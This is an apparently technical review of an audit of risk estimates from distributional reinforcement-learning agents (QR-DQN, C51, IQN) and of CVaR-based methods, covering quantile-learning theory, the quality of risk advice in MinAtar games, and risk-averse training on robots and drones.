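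An audit of a strong Atari agent trained with sticky actions is still needed. Prasad tried to train such agents on a single consumer graphics card, with three seeds for each of the two games, but the agents didn't reach competitive scores. The audit leaves them out because false claims from a weak agent would prove little. For now, the evidence of large false claims at full Atari scale comes from a single *Breakout* agent.

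### How two quantiles can predict a return that never happens

In theory, a risk head might predict the wrong spread however long it trains. In *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2024) study the learning rule behind QR-DQN in a simpler setting, with a fixed policy and a table with separate entries for every state instead of a neural network. They prove that the predictions converge, but generally not to the true return distribution, because each update keeps only a fixed number of quantiles and discards the rest of the information before the next update.

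In the paper's example, a process moves at random between two states. The first always gives a reward of 2, the second always gives −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The highest conceivable return is 20 (2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …). Reaching it would require staying in the first state forever, which has probability zero. Yet with two quantiles, the learning rule assigns a probability of one half to a return of exactly 20.

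The upper of the two outputs estimates the 75% quantile. Suppose the process stays in the first state 60% of the time.

1. The algorithm builds its targets by adding the reward of 2 to 0.9 times each output for the next state. Both outputs of the next state count equally.
2. The target that comes from the first state's own upper output therefore has a weight of 30%. It is also the largest target.
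3. If the largest target has 30% of the weight, the 75% quantile falls on it. The upper output becomes 2 plus 0.9 times itself.
4. The only number that equals 2 plus 0.9 times itself is 20.

The calculation for this output no longer includes the 40% chance of leaving. The error also spreads to the other outputs, which end up too high because their targets use the false 20.

More quantiles reduce the problem. One output still settles on 20, but it carries less of the total probability, and with 100 quantiles Rowland and colleagues get a very close fit to the true distribution. Likewise, if a bad state tends to persist, the lowest output can settle on a worst case that never happens. With 51 quantiles, CVaR at α = 0.1 averages roughly the lowest five, so a single false value would have about a fifth of the weight in the estimate.

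For a fixed policy and rewards within fixed limits, there is also a general bound on the error. With $m$ quantiles, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the settled prediction and the truth is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{2m(1-\gamma)},$$

where $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$ is the range of possible returns. The bound shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. But with the audit's 51 quantiles and a γ of 0.99 it comes to 98% of the whole range, which guarantees practically nothing. To bring it down to 1%, a head would need 5,000 quantiles. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller.

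More quantiles also take more training. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with $m$ quantiles and a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the distance between the predictions and the point where they settle is proportional to $\sqrt{m/T}$ after $T$ updates, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of quantiles therefore takes about twice as many updates for the same precision. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) derives the same rate, with samples in place of updates, for a method that first estimates a model of the environment and then computes the quantiles from it.

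These results show that quantile learning can get the distribution right with enough quantiles and data, but they don't guarantee this for the agents in the audit. Both 2026 analyses assume a fixed policy and a separate table entry for each state, and the convergence rate for the learning rule also requires rewards that vary continuously. A MinAtar agent changes its policy throughout training, uses one network for all states and collects rewards in whole points.

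A risk head can be useful even when its predicted distributions have the wrong shape, which helps explain how an agent with such a head can still play well. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared a 128-quantile learner with the ordinary method for predicting average returns in nine small environments. When movement between states was random, the quantile learner often predicted the average more accurately, even if rewards were fixed. Its updates are limited in size, so one extreme outcome can't throw the prediction far off. In the fully deterministic environment, the ordinary method was far better.

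### Where the false risk comes from

The loss of information in quantile learning can't be the whole explanation, because some other error must create the spread in predicted returns in the doomed states. Every future from those states gives the same return, so all the correct targets equal that one number, and any number of quantiles can represent it exactly.

Prasad attributes the errors to the training process as a whole. The network is trained on targets based on its own predictions while its policy keeps changing. It only approximates those targets, and random noise in training adds to the error. Ranking the warnings by strength then moves the largest errors to the top. Part of the predicted spread may also come from the agent's lack of knowledge rather than from randomness in the environment. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) try to separate the two.

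C51 and IQN show the same pattern as QR-DQN, which supports this view, but less strongly than it may seem. C51 doesn't have the quantile problem described above, which suggests a cause that all three algorithms share, but it has a problem of its own. Rowland and colleagues point out that its fixed grid keeps spreading probability out even in a fully deterministic environment. With the audit's grid spacing of 0.8, by a simple calculation, ten updates in a row could turn a certain return into one with a standard deviation of up to about 1.2. Much of that spread would affect both actions alike, but it might not cancel exactly. Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan also argue that the way a network represents distributions strongly influences how it generalises. QR-DQN and C51 could therefore be wrong for partly different reasons.

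Three further probes test whether the false claims come from weak or unfinished agents. The first follows three *Breakout* agents through training.

| Training steps | Flagged claims refuted | Average claim in the top 2% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 81% | 0.135 | 8.6 |
| 1 million | 88% | 0.138 | 11.1 |
| 2 million | 86% | 0.177 | 14.3 |
| 3 million | 83% | 0.181 | 14.4 |

The false claims appear early, and training for six times as long doesn't make them rarer. Prasad stresses that the strongest claims even grow, as they did in all 15 QR-DQN runs. That growth is less worrying than it sounds, because the average claim rose by about a third between the first row and the last, while the agent's score rose by about two-thirds. The false risk therefore shrank relative to the score.

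The second probe found no sign that agents that play better make truer claims. Across all 33 agents, the rank correlation between final score and refutation rate was −0.07, and within single games it ranged from −0.23 to 0.12. With only 11 agents per game, the probe could have missed a moderate relationship.

In the third and most revealing check, Prasad showed each tested state to the four other QR-DQN agents trained on the same game. For a flagged state, they typically predicted an excess gap only 3.8% as large as the one the original agent predicted. Agents can disagree without being wrong, because a return distribution depends on how the agent plays afterwards and the five agents play differently. But if the large gaps came from a feature of the game or a systematic bias in the learning rule, more than one agent should predict them, so most of the flagged claims look like accidents of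 a single training run.

This is consistent with selection. Suppose no state had a real trade-off and an agent's errors followed a bell curve. The top 2% of its ranking would then be errors averaging about 2.4 standard deviations, even though nothing in the game set those states apart. Another agent would make its largest errors in different states. Selection therefore explains why the false claims are concentrated in the flagged states and why other agents don't repeat them, but not why the errors are so large.

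It is still unclear what role the changing policy plays in strong false warnings, because none of the probes holds the policy fixed. The corridor results suggest that bootstrapping from a changing policy isn't enough to cause them. The corridor's two actions always have the same average, so the mean-greedy choice can flip with the slightest change in the network, yet the heads still ranked the gambles well. False risk did appear in the corridor with faint gambles, where the audit refuted six of ten claims in states with nothing at stake, but those claims averaged only 0.008.

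Bootstrapped targets also don't seem to be the only cause. When the heads got the extra training on measured returns described earlier, the share of refuted claims in other states went up. Prasad takes this to mean that a little training on measured returns can't undo the effects of bootstrapping. It could equally mean that the network carries errors over between states that look alike. In *Breakout*, for example, a ball just out of reach looks much like one the paddle can still catch. Freezing an agent's policy, training its head further and repeating the audit would help separate these explanations.

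All of the audit's results come from one preprint by one author, and no independent group appears to have replicated or publicly criticised it. Checking the results should not take much work, since Prasad has released the code, the trained agents and the raw returns. The audit also covers only three algorithms, all of which choose among a few discrete actions. It leaves out agents that use continuous controls, such as steering angles, learn from fixed datasets, or plan with a learned model of their environment.

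## Does following the risk advice beat chance, or beat ignoring risk?

Following the risk advice beat chance for some agents in the three MinAtar games but not for others. The QR-DQN heads' advice was much better than chance in *Breakout*, about the same as chance in *Asterix*, and apparently worse than chance in *Seaquest*.

The advice depends only on how the head ranks the actions, so it can be good even when a risk claim is refuted. Prasad therefore scored the advice separately, using the rollouts from the audit.

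### Scoring the advice

In each flagged state, the test compares the risk advice with the mean-greedy rule for choosing between the two audited actions. The rollouts show which action is really safer. At α = 0.1, an action's true CVaR is the average of the worst 200 of its 2,000 measured returns.

Sometimes those averages are too close to tell apart, and a score for the advice would reflect only noise. The test therefore counts only decidable states, where resampling the rollouts shows a difference in true CVaR at the 95% level. This excludes the doomed states in *Breakout*, for example, where every future is the same and so neither action is safer. For QR-DQN, 89 of the 210 flagged states were decidable.

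The simplest score is the share of decidable states in which a rule picks the safer action. CVaR regret measures how large the mistakes are. It is the true CVaR of the safer action minus that of the chosen action, so a correct pick has zero regret. If the true CVaRs are 5 and 3, picking the wrong action gives a regret of 2. A rule that makes this mistake in one of four such states picks the safer action 75% of the time and has an average regret of 0.5.

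Good risk advice has to beat both a coin flip and the mean-greedy choice, which is what the agent would do without the advice. A coin flip is right half the time, so advice that reliably does better must contain some information about which action is safer. But if the advice were right 60% of the time and the mean-greedy choice 75% of the time, following the advice would still make the agent less safe.

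### Results in the three games

These are the results at α = 0.1. Prasad gives no regrets for IQN.

| Algorithm and game | Decidable states | Safer picks, advice | Safer picks, mean-greedy | Regret, advice | Regret, mean-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, *Breakout* | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| QR-DQN, *Seaquest* | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| QR-DQN, *Asterix* | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
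| C51, *Breakout* | 17 | 65% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C51, *Seaquest* | 18 | 28% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C51, *Asterix* | 14 | 36% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| IQN, *Breakout* | – | 79% | 42% | – | – |
| IQN, *Seaquest* | – | 51% | 49% | – | – |
| IQN, *Asterix* | – | 47% | 73% | – | – |

The QR-DQN advice in *Breakout* is the clearest success. It was right in 22 of 27 states, while the mean-greedy choice was right in 12. The mean-greedy mistakes were also worse, with an average loss of about 2.4, compared with 1.1 for the advice.

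The numbers are nearly the reverse in *Seaquest*, where the advice was right in 12 of 35 states and the mean-greedy choice in 22. Prasad writes that following the advice leads to roughly three times as much regret as ignoring risk, but the figures at α = 0.1 show a little more than twice as much.

C51's advice did worse than the mean-greedy choice in every game. In *Breakout*, the advice was right almost as often, in 11 states compared with 12. But its six wrong picks added about 1.3 each to its regret, compared with 0.3 for each of the five mean-greedy mistakes, so its regret was 4.5 times as high.

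IQN's results match QR-DQN's only in *Breakout*, although Prasad describes the pattern as the same throughout. In *Seaquest*, IQN's advice was no better or worse than chance, while QR-DQN's was worse. In *Asterix*, IQN's advice was right 47% of the time, which is close to chance, though Prasad calls it inverted. Following it would still have been a mistake, because the mean-greedy choice was right 73% of the time.

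We can't predict whether the advice will help from the game or the algorithm alone. In *Breakout*, the advice appears to work except when it comes from C51. In *Asterix*, following the advice of either IQN or C51 does worse than the mean-greedy choice, although IQN seems to be the better source of advice.

### Was the advice in Seaquest really worse than chance?

A coin flip would pick the safer action in 17 or 18 of 35 states on average, and the QR-DQN advice managed 12. The probability that a fair coin does this badly or worse is

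$$\frac{1}{2^{35}}\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{35}{k} \approx 0.045.$$

This one-sided probability counts only results at the low end. An equally lopsided result at the high end would also have been worth reporting, and counting both ends doubles the probability to 0.09. The result at α = 0.1 is therefore weak evidence by itself.

The evidence is much stronger at α = 0.25, where the advice was right in only 24% of decidable states and Prasad gives a one-sided probability of 0.0008. Both figures are consistent with nine correct picks out of 38.

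But the audit made 18 such comparisons with a coin flip, covering three algorithms, three games and two levels of α. Even if every head's advice were random, about one of them would probably do badly enough to give a probability below 0.05. A simple and rather strict correction is to multiply each probability by 18. That turns 0.045 into 0.81, which is no evidence, and 0.0008 into about 0.014, which is still fairly convincing. The evidence for success in *Breakout* is about as strong, since a coin would get 22 or more right out of 27 with a probability of 0.0008.

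These calculations also treat the states as independent, although they come from only five agents. If one agent consistently misjudges a certain position of the submarine, several of its flagged states may contain the same mistake. Suppose the 38 states carried only as much information as 16 independent ones. Four correct picks out of 16 is about the same percentage, but coin flips would give four or fewer correct picks 4% of the time. Counting agents instead of states could never give a one-sided probability below 1/32, or about 0.03, even if all five agents did worse than chance.

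The comparison with the mean-greedy choice is less certain in *Seaquest* than in *Breakout*. Only states where the two rules disagree can show which is better, and exactly one rule is right in each. The published totals don't show how many such states there were. In *Breakout*, the advice must have been right in at least 15 of 20 disagreements, or in a larger share of a smaller number. Chance would produce a result that good at most about 2% of the time. In *Seaquest*, the advice could have been wrong in all of 10 disagreements, which is very unlikely by chance, or in 22 of 34, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The raw returns would show the exact number of disagreements.

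It seems safe to say that the QR-DQN advice in *Seaquest* didn't help, and it was probably systematically backwards. C51's advice in the same game was right in five of 18 states, which supports this interpretation, but IQN's 51% does not.

### Why not do the opposite?

Advice that is reliably wrong is useful in principle, because one can reverse it. If an adviser is right 34% of the time, a listener who always does the opposite will be right 66% of the time. Random advice is right half the time, and nothing can be done to improve it.

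It is hard to know when to reverse the advice. Doing the opposite of the QR-DQN advice in *Breakout* would have cut the correct picks from 22 to five. Prasad found no way to tell whether advice is backwards except by checking it against the rollouts. An engineer with a simulator could check the advice in a sample of states and, if it is backwards there, reverse it in the rest, but would have to check again for every newly trained agent. Without a simulator, advice that may be backwards is worse than advice known to be useless, because nobody would follow the useless advice.

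Reversing the advice would also have gained very little over ignoring risk. In *Seaquest*, the opposite of the advice was right in 23 of 35 states, and the mean-greedy choice, which ignores risk, was right in 22.

The similarity of those two numbers suggests how the advice could do worse than chance even if the head learned nothing backwards. This explanation is an inference from the published totals, and neither Prasad nor anyone else appears to have tested it. Suppose the predicted means contain some real information about which action is safer, but the predicted spreads are mostly noise. If the head also tends to predict a wider spread for the action with the higher mean, it will usually advise taking the other action. The advice then goes against the means, which are a fairly good guide, because of spreads that are mostly noise, and it is wrong whenever the means are right.

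The two rules may have disagreed in most states in *Seaquest*, and in *Asterix* for QR-DQN. If they disagreed in every state, their correct picks would add up to the number of states. The picks add up to 34 out of 35 in *Seaquest* and 27 out of 27 for QR-DQN in *Asterix*. This is only a hint, because the totals would look the same if the rules often agreed and were right half the time when they did.

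### How can risk advice help where there is no trade-off?

The audit confirmed no risk trade-offs in *Breakout*, yet the QR-DQN advice there was right 81% of the time. These results are consistent because a state can have a safer action without having a trade-off. If one action dominates the other, it is both safer and better on average.

Suppose an action A really returns 2, 4, 6 or 8 with equal chance, and B really returns 1, 3, 5 or 7. A is better throughout, so the true excess gap is zero. Now suppose the head predicts the following:

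| Action | True returns | Predicted returns | Predicted mean | Predicted CVaR at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| B | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 5 | 1 |

The head predicts that B is a gamble with a higher average than A. This is false, and the audit would refute it with enough rollouts. But the advice to take A is correct, because B, the mean-greedy choice, is worse in every respect. By following the risk advice, the agent avoids the mistake that the wrong average would have caused, and it gives up nothing for the extra safety.

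Prasad doesn't discuss this possibility, but the published numbers support it. Suppose the safer action in some state has the lower average, and let $g$ be the difference in true CVaR. At α = 0.1, the safer action is ahead by an average of $g$ over the worst tenth of outcomes, so the total amount by which it is ahead is at least $0.1g$. Because its average is lower, the total amount by which it is behind must be larger. The excess gap is twice the smaller of these two totals, so it is at least $0.2g$.

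In *Breakout*, the mean-greedy choice was the riskier action in 15 states, with an average loss of about 2.4. If these had all been real trade-offs, their excess gaps would have averaged at least 0.48, about seven times the typical noise limit of 0.07. But the gaps Prasad measured in the flagged states are close to zero, so in most of the 15 states the mean-greedy action was probably worse on average as well as riskier.

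It isn't clear why the low quantiles would be a better guide than the mean. One possibility is that the largest errors are in the high quantiles, which affect the mean but not the CVaR. The false return of 20 in the two-state example from Rowland and colleagues was an error of this kind. This explanation would also fit Dabney and colleagues' earlier finding that cautious IQN agents scored more points on average in two Atari games. One could test it directly by checking how often the advised action also had the higher measured mean.

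If this explanation is right, the *Breakout* result is a good sign for the agent's play but gives little evidence that it understands risk. People who ask for risk advice usually want to know when to give up some average return for safety. These games seem to offer few such choices, so they can't show whether the advice would be right when one came up.

### Two tasks where safety is a real choice

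RISKYGRID, the corridor with known gambles, does test this because its two actions differ only in risk. The QR-DQN advice was right in 99 to 100% of the 143 decidable states the audit found, with almost no regret.

The advice's 100% score is less impressive than it looks, because the guaranteed reward is always the safer option. An agent that had learned only "never gamble" would get the same score without estimating how large each gamble was. The strong correlation between predicted and measured gaps shows that these heads had learned more than that, but the advice score doesn't depend on this extra knowledge. In a harder test, the action that is usually safe would sometimes be the risky one.

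*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which an agent moves along a chain of 11 states and decides at each whether to replace a machine. Never replacing it gives the best average return, but near the end of the chain, keeping the machine produces a reward that varies enormously. To get the best CVaR at α = 0.1, the agent should replace the machine there, even though this lowers its average return.

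Dong and colleagues trained several methods on the same 100,000 steps of random behaviour and measured the CVaR of whole episodes, using four random seeds per method. IQN and their own method, which uses a generative model to turn random noise into predicted returns, both reached the best possible CVaR after about 600 training steps. Ordinary Q-learning, which predicts only averages, quickly found the policy with the best average but never learned to avoid the risk. C51's advice did poorly again, as it had not found the cautious policy after 5,000 steps.

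This experiment shows that choosing by CVaR can beat ignoring risk when the two conflict. The test is small, though, because the best cautious policy differs from the best average policy at only one state in the chain. Success depends on ranking two actions correctly there, which a head could do while getting the size of the risk badly wrong. These agents also used CVaR during training, unlike the agents in Prasad's main audit. In the paper's much larger set of robot tasks, the agents choose actions by their predicted average, so those results are not evidence about risk advice.

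### Caution on a real drone

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, tested risk advice on a physical 27.5-gram quadcopter. It had to reach a goal among obstacles that it could detect only with four laser beams, each with a 4-metre range. An IQN agent learned the task in simulation, with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 25 for a collision and smaller penalties for flying close to an obstacle or taking too long.

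Liu and colleagues then varied the same agent's caution by changing α. They also built an adaptive version that lowers α when the spread in the lower half of the predicted returns grows, and raises it when the spread shrinks. Each version flew through 100 random simulated environments at each of three obstacle densities. The table shows the results with 12 obstacles. Time-outs are runs that ended in neither success nor a collision.

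| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Timed out | Navigation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-greedy (α = 1) | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

The most cautious fixed setting had fewer than half as many collisions as the mean-greedy agent, a difference far too large to be luck in 100 runs. But it barely increased the number of successful flights, because most of the avoided collisions became time-outs. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a collision is than a time-out. With only two obstacles, caution made almost no difference. The agent collided in 9% of runs at α = 0.1 and 12% at α = 1.

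In real flights, the drone completed all 15 runs at α = 0.1 and all 15 with the adaptive version. The mean-greedy agent crashed in five of its 15 runs, including all three in the most cluttered room. Every version, cautious or not, got stuck in the corner of a U-shaped barrier, a shape the agent had probably seldom met in training.

These results are good evidence that the cautious policy as a whole is safer than the mean-greedy one, but weaker evidence that each piece of advice was right or that the predicted distributions were accurate. The cautious policy could be safer simply because it generally flies slowly and keeps away from obstacles, and a simple speed limit might have achieved some of the same benefit. The adaptive version is harder to explain this way, since it had about as few collisions as the most cautious setting but was much faster. Its predicted spread probably does indicate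 something about where caution is useful, though that could be as simple as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the lasers measure directly.

Prasad's test, by contrast, checks each piece of advice against what would really happen, but only in the flagged states, and the agent returns to mean-greedy play after the chosen action. An agent that followed the advice at every step would reach different states and face different risks. It could do well overall even if the advice failed in the top 2% of the ranking, as long as the advice was good in the other 98%. To separate good advice from general caution, an experiment could run complete episodes with three agents: one that follows the advice, one that ignores risk, and one that is as cautious as the first but at random moments.

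## Does training an agent to avoid risk make its estimates truer?

There is little reason to think so. Training an agent to avoid risk can greatly improve its worst outcomes, but when Prasad audited agents trained this way, nearly all of their strongest risk claims were still false.

An agent can learn to avoid bad outcomes without learning to predict them correctly. A driver who never goes faster than 20 km/h will have few serious accidents even if she has no idea which junctions are dangerous. An agent can also predict every return distribution correctly and still choose badly for a cautious user, because the usual way of choosing actions by CVaR doesn't maximise the CVaR of the whole episode's return.

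### Static and dynamic CVaR

Static CVaR is the CVaR of the whole episode's return. To measure it at α = 0.05, one can run a policy for 1,000 episodes and average the 50 lowest returns.

Dynamic CVaR applies the measure again at every step, working backwards from the end. The value of the last step is the CVaR of its reward. For each earlier step, the calculation adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state and takes the CVaR of the sum. In symbols, for a policy π,

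$$D(x,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R + \gamma D(X',\pi(X'))\big].$$

Dynamic CVaR is convenient because a policy that depends only on the current state can maximise it. But it is hard to interpret because it measures the worst cases of values that are already worst cases. Lim and Malik give one example where it is lower than the static CVaR and another where it is higher.

Static CVaR is easier to interpret, but maximising it can require the agent to remember rewards it has already received. Suppose a fair coin first gives the agent 0 or 3. It then reaches the same state either way and chooses between a sure 2 and a second coin flip that pays 0 or 6. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, there are four possible policies:

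| Policy | Equally likely returns | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 2 | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 2 |
| Always gamble | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 1.5 |
| Gamble only after a 0 | 0, 5, 5, 6 | 2.5 |
| Gamble only after a 3 | 2, 2, 3, 9 | 2 |

The best policy gambles after a 0 and takes the sure 2 after a 3. After a 0, the sure 2 leaves a poor total of 2, while the gamble offers an even chance of 6. An agent that sees only the current state can't follow this policy, because the state is the same in both cases. Remembering past rewards can also justify more risk after a good start, as Lim and Malik point out, because the agent has already collected a lot.

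### Correct predictions, wrong choice

Dabney and colleagues' risk-averse IQN agents choose actions by the CVaR of future returns, ignoring past rewards. During training, they use the same rule to pick the next action for the training target. Lim and Malik show how this can go wrong even in a problem where the best policy needs no memory.

With probability 0.7, the agent receives 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, it chooses between a sure 0.05 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The gamble pays nothing 30% of the time, so its worst 20% of outcomes are all 0 and its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0. The sure option has a CVaR of 0.05, so the agent takes it.

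| Choice in the second state | Episode returns | Average | Static CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.05 | 0.05 (30%), 1 (70%) | 0.715 | 0.05 |
| Gamble | 0 (9%), 1 (91%) | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Always gambling would have been much better. It ends with nothing in only 9% of episodes, so the worst 20% of episodes are made up of 9% that score 0 and 11% that score 1, for an average of 0.55. An agent that ignored risk would have gambled and got both a better average and a better CVaR.

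The agent's predictions are correct throughout, but applying a level of 0.2 in the second state is a mistake. Only 30% of episodes reach that state, so the worst 20% of all episodes correspond to two-thirds of those that do. At α = 0.67, the gamble has a CVaR of 0.55 and the sure option still has 0.05.

The usual rule doesn't reliably maximise dynamic CVaR either. Suppose the agent must instead decide at the start whether to take a sure 0.05 or play both stages, with no choice in the second. The whole game has a CVaR of 0.55, so an agent following the rule plays. Under dynamic CVaR, the second stage is worth 0, which makes the first stage a 30% chance of 0 and a 70% chance of 1. The worst 20% of those outcomes are all 0, so the sure 0.05 has the higher dynamic CVaR.

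Lim and Malik state that, in general, training with the usual rule leads to neither the best static policy nor the best dynamic one, even when the best policy depends only on the current state. To repair this, they give the agent a moving threshold.

1. At the start, the agent takes the action with the highest CVaR and sets the threshold $s$ to the α-quantile of that action's predicted return.
2. After each reward $r$, it replaces $s$ with $(s-r)/\gamma$, the return it still needs to reach the original threshold.
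3. It then takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall, $\mathbb{E}[\max(s-Z,0)]$, where $Z$ is the action's return.

In the example, if the head correctly predicts the returns from always gambling, the 20% quantile is 1. In the second state, the guaranteed 0.05 falls short of 1 by 0.95, while the gamble falls short by 0.3 on average, so the agent gambles.

But the repaired rule can also get stuck. If the head's predictions are based on the agent taking the sure 0.05, the 20% quantile is 0.05. The sure option never falls short of that threshold, while the gamble falls short by an average of 0.015. So the agent takes the sure option, which makes its predictions correct and keeps the threshold at 0.05. Lim and Malik prove that correct predictions for the best policy can be stable under their training rule, but they leave open whether training reaches them from other starting points,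 though it did in the simple problems they tried.

In one of Lim and Malik's tests, an agent chose three times between a reward averaging 1 and a steadier one averaging 0.8. Repeating the more variable choice lets some of the luck cancel out, so the best fixed policy makes that choice all three times when α is above about 0.63. The usual rule chose the steadier reward at the last step for any α below about 0.83, because it ignored the rewards already received. Their version did better than the usual rule at every α they tested.

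They also trained agents on the Atari game *Asterix* for 30 million steps at α = 0.25, with three random seeds. The usual rule produced a lower average and a lower CVaR than ignoring risk, and the repaired rule produced the best CVaR overall. They acknowledge that longer training might change the order.

### Auditing agents trained to avoid risk

Prasad trained three QR-DQN agents for each of the three MinAtar games with the usual rule at α = 0.25. The agents also chose actions by CVaR during the audit, so the rollouts measured the policy the agents' predictions were supposed to describe.

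The audit refuted 37 to 41 of the 42 flagged claims in each game (88–98%). It confirmed none of the 147 claims tested in each game, and the correlations between predicted and measured excess gaps were 0.06, 0.04 and −0.02. The agents played competently, averaging 16.7 points in *Breakout* and 18.4 in *Asterix*, compared with 14.6 and 22.1 for the QR-DQN agents trained without regard to risk.

The audit refuted 66–84% of flagged claims from those ordinary agents. The rate was higher for the cautious agents, perhaps because they made larger claims, which are easier to refute. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training agents to avoid risk made their estimates worse.

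The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the head still learns from its own earlier output, and CVaR only changes which next action supplies that output. Choosing actions by CVaR may also add error, though the audit doesn't test this. The rule picks the next action whose worst outcomes look best, and when predictions are noisy, that will often be an action whose worst outcomes the head has overestimated.

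The result doesn't show that the agents chose badly. A false claim about the best outcomes counts as refuted, but it doesn't affect a choice made by CVaR, which depends only on the worst outcomes. Prasad reports these agents' refuted claims, correlations and average scores, but not whether their risk advice was right or their worst episodes improved.

The evidence does not fully support Prasad's conclusion that cautious policies built on raw quantile heads, including Lim and Malik's, act on false risk estimates at the critical moments. The audited agents used the rule that Lim and Malik criticise. An agent using Lim and Malik's moving threshold would make different choices, so it would have different returns to predict.

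### Methods that improve the worst outcomes

Much of the research on training for risk tests only how well the finished policy performs. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a maze with a short route and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. On the short route, it has a 20% chance of meeting a guard, who takes 32 points on average. The expected loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, so the short route has the better average score, but the long route has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

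| Method | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, ignoring risk | 3 | −73 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only when acting | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and when acting | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The second row shows what can happen when an ordinary trained agent uses its own risk estimates to choose every action. Its predictions assume that it will return to mean-greedy choices after the current action. If it keeps choosing by CVaR instead, the predictions describe a policy it no longer follows. Greenberg and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as noisy and seemingly meaningless. The agent did slightly worse than if it had stood still, which always incurs a penalty of 32.

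Using CVaR in training as well removes this mismatch. The agent's CVaR improved from −73 to −32, but its average return was also −32, the same as if it had never moved. Greenberg and colleagues call this problem "blindness to success". They traced it in another standard method, which adjusts the policy using only the worst 5% of episodes in each batch. Early in training, about 10% of episodes reached the target by the long route, but none were ever among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, nearly all the worst episodes had the same return of −32, so the method had nothing left to learn from.

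The paper's own method, CeSoR, starts by learning from all episodes and gradually restricts learning to the worst ones. It also samples difficult conditions, such as mazes with a guard, more often. It found the long route and raised the CVaR to −7, while its average return was only one point below that of the agent that ignored risk. CeSoR learns from the returns of complete episodes and needs no risk head, so its success doesn't show whether risk estimates are true. It requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but harder elsewhere.

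In a second task, the agent decides how many computer servers to run, and demand surges about once every three days. In the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's costs were 17% lower than the standard method's and 44% lower than those of an agent trained for the best average, though its average cost was 7% higher than that agent's. The standard method kept eight servers running all the time, while CeSoR usually kept five and added more during a surge, so the benefit in this task came from more than general caution.

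### Faster driving with fewer crashes

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast on rough ground. Several networks predict return distributions, and the agent maximises the CVaR of their combined prediction. The car's speed limit starts low and rises as long as the predicted CVaR supports going faster. They compared this method with soft actor-critic, a standard method that maximises the average return while encouraging varied actions. Failures in the table are crashes or rollovers during training, and speeds are in metres per second.

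| Setting | Failures, standard | Failures, RACER | Speed, standard | Speed, RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 4 | 2 | 2.92 | 3.32 |
| Simulation, flat ground | 287 | 69 | 5.87 | 6.81 |
| Simulation, bumpy ground | 363 | 100 | 4.23 | 4.59 |

The real car's failures are too few to prove much, although the standard method had two failures above 2 m/s and RACER had none. The simulation results, averaged over five training runs, leave little doubt that RACER is safer during training. RACER also ended up faster on both kinds of simulated ground, so it was not safer only because it was slower. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that with fewer crashes to learn from, the network has more capacity to predict ordinary driving.

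The rising speed limit explains only part of the improvement. Without it, RACER had 108 failures on flat ground and 152 on bumpy ground, still far fewer than the standard method had. Focusing on the worst 10% of outcomes led to far fewer failures and faster driving than ignoring risk did. Focusing on the worst 5% or less made the car much slower.

Training for CVaR doesn't guarantee any of this. WCSAC, an earlier method, also maximises CVaR, but it had 445 failures on bumpy ground, more than the standard method. It models every return distribution as a bell curve, which can't represent a high chance of a normal drive together with a small chance of a rollover.

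Stachowicz and Levine looked directly at the risk estimates in a simulated drive that ended in a rollover. Shortly before the rollover, only one of the networks predicted that a failure was possible. The average prediction stayed high, but the CVaR of the combined prediction fell sharply. The warning was correct, but it is a single example from a drive known to have ended badly, so it doesn't show how often the networks give the same warning when nothing is wrong.

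### Keeping track of past rewards

An agent can follow policies that depend on past rewards if its state includes a running total of them. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that this is enough to maximise static CVaR. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues call the running total the stock. After a reward $r$, the stock $c$ becomes $(c+r)/\gamma$, which keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. With γ = 0.9, for example, rewards of 1 and then 2 raise the stock from 0 to 1.11 and then to 3.46.

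They added the stock to QR-DQN and tested the agent in small gridworlds and in *Pong*. By changing the starting stock, they could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores in *Pong*. The stock therefore gives useful control over returns in a full Atari game, although hitting a chosen score is a different task from avoiding the worst scores.

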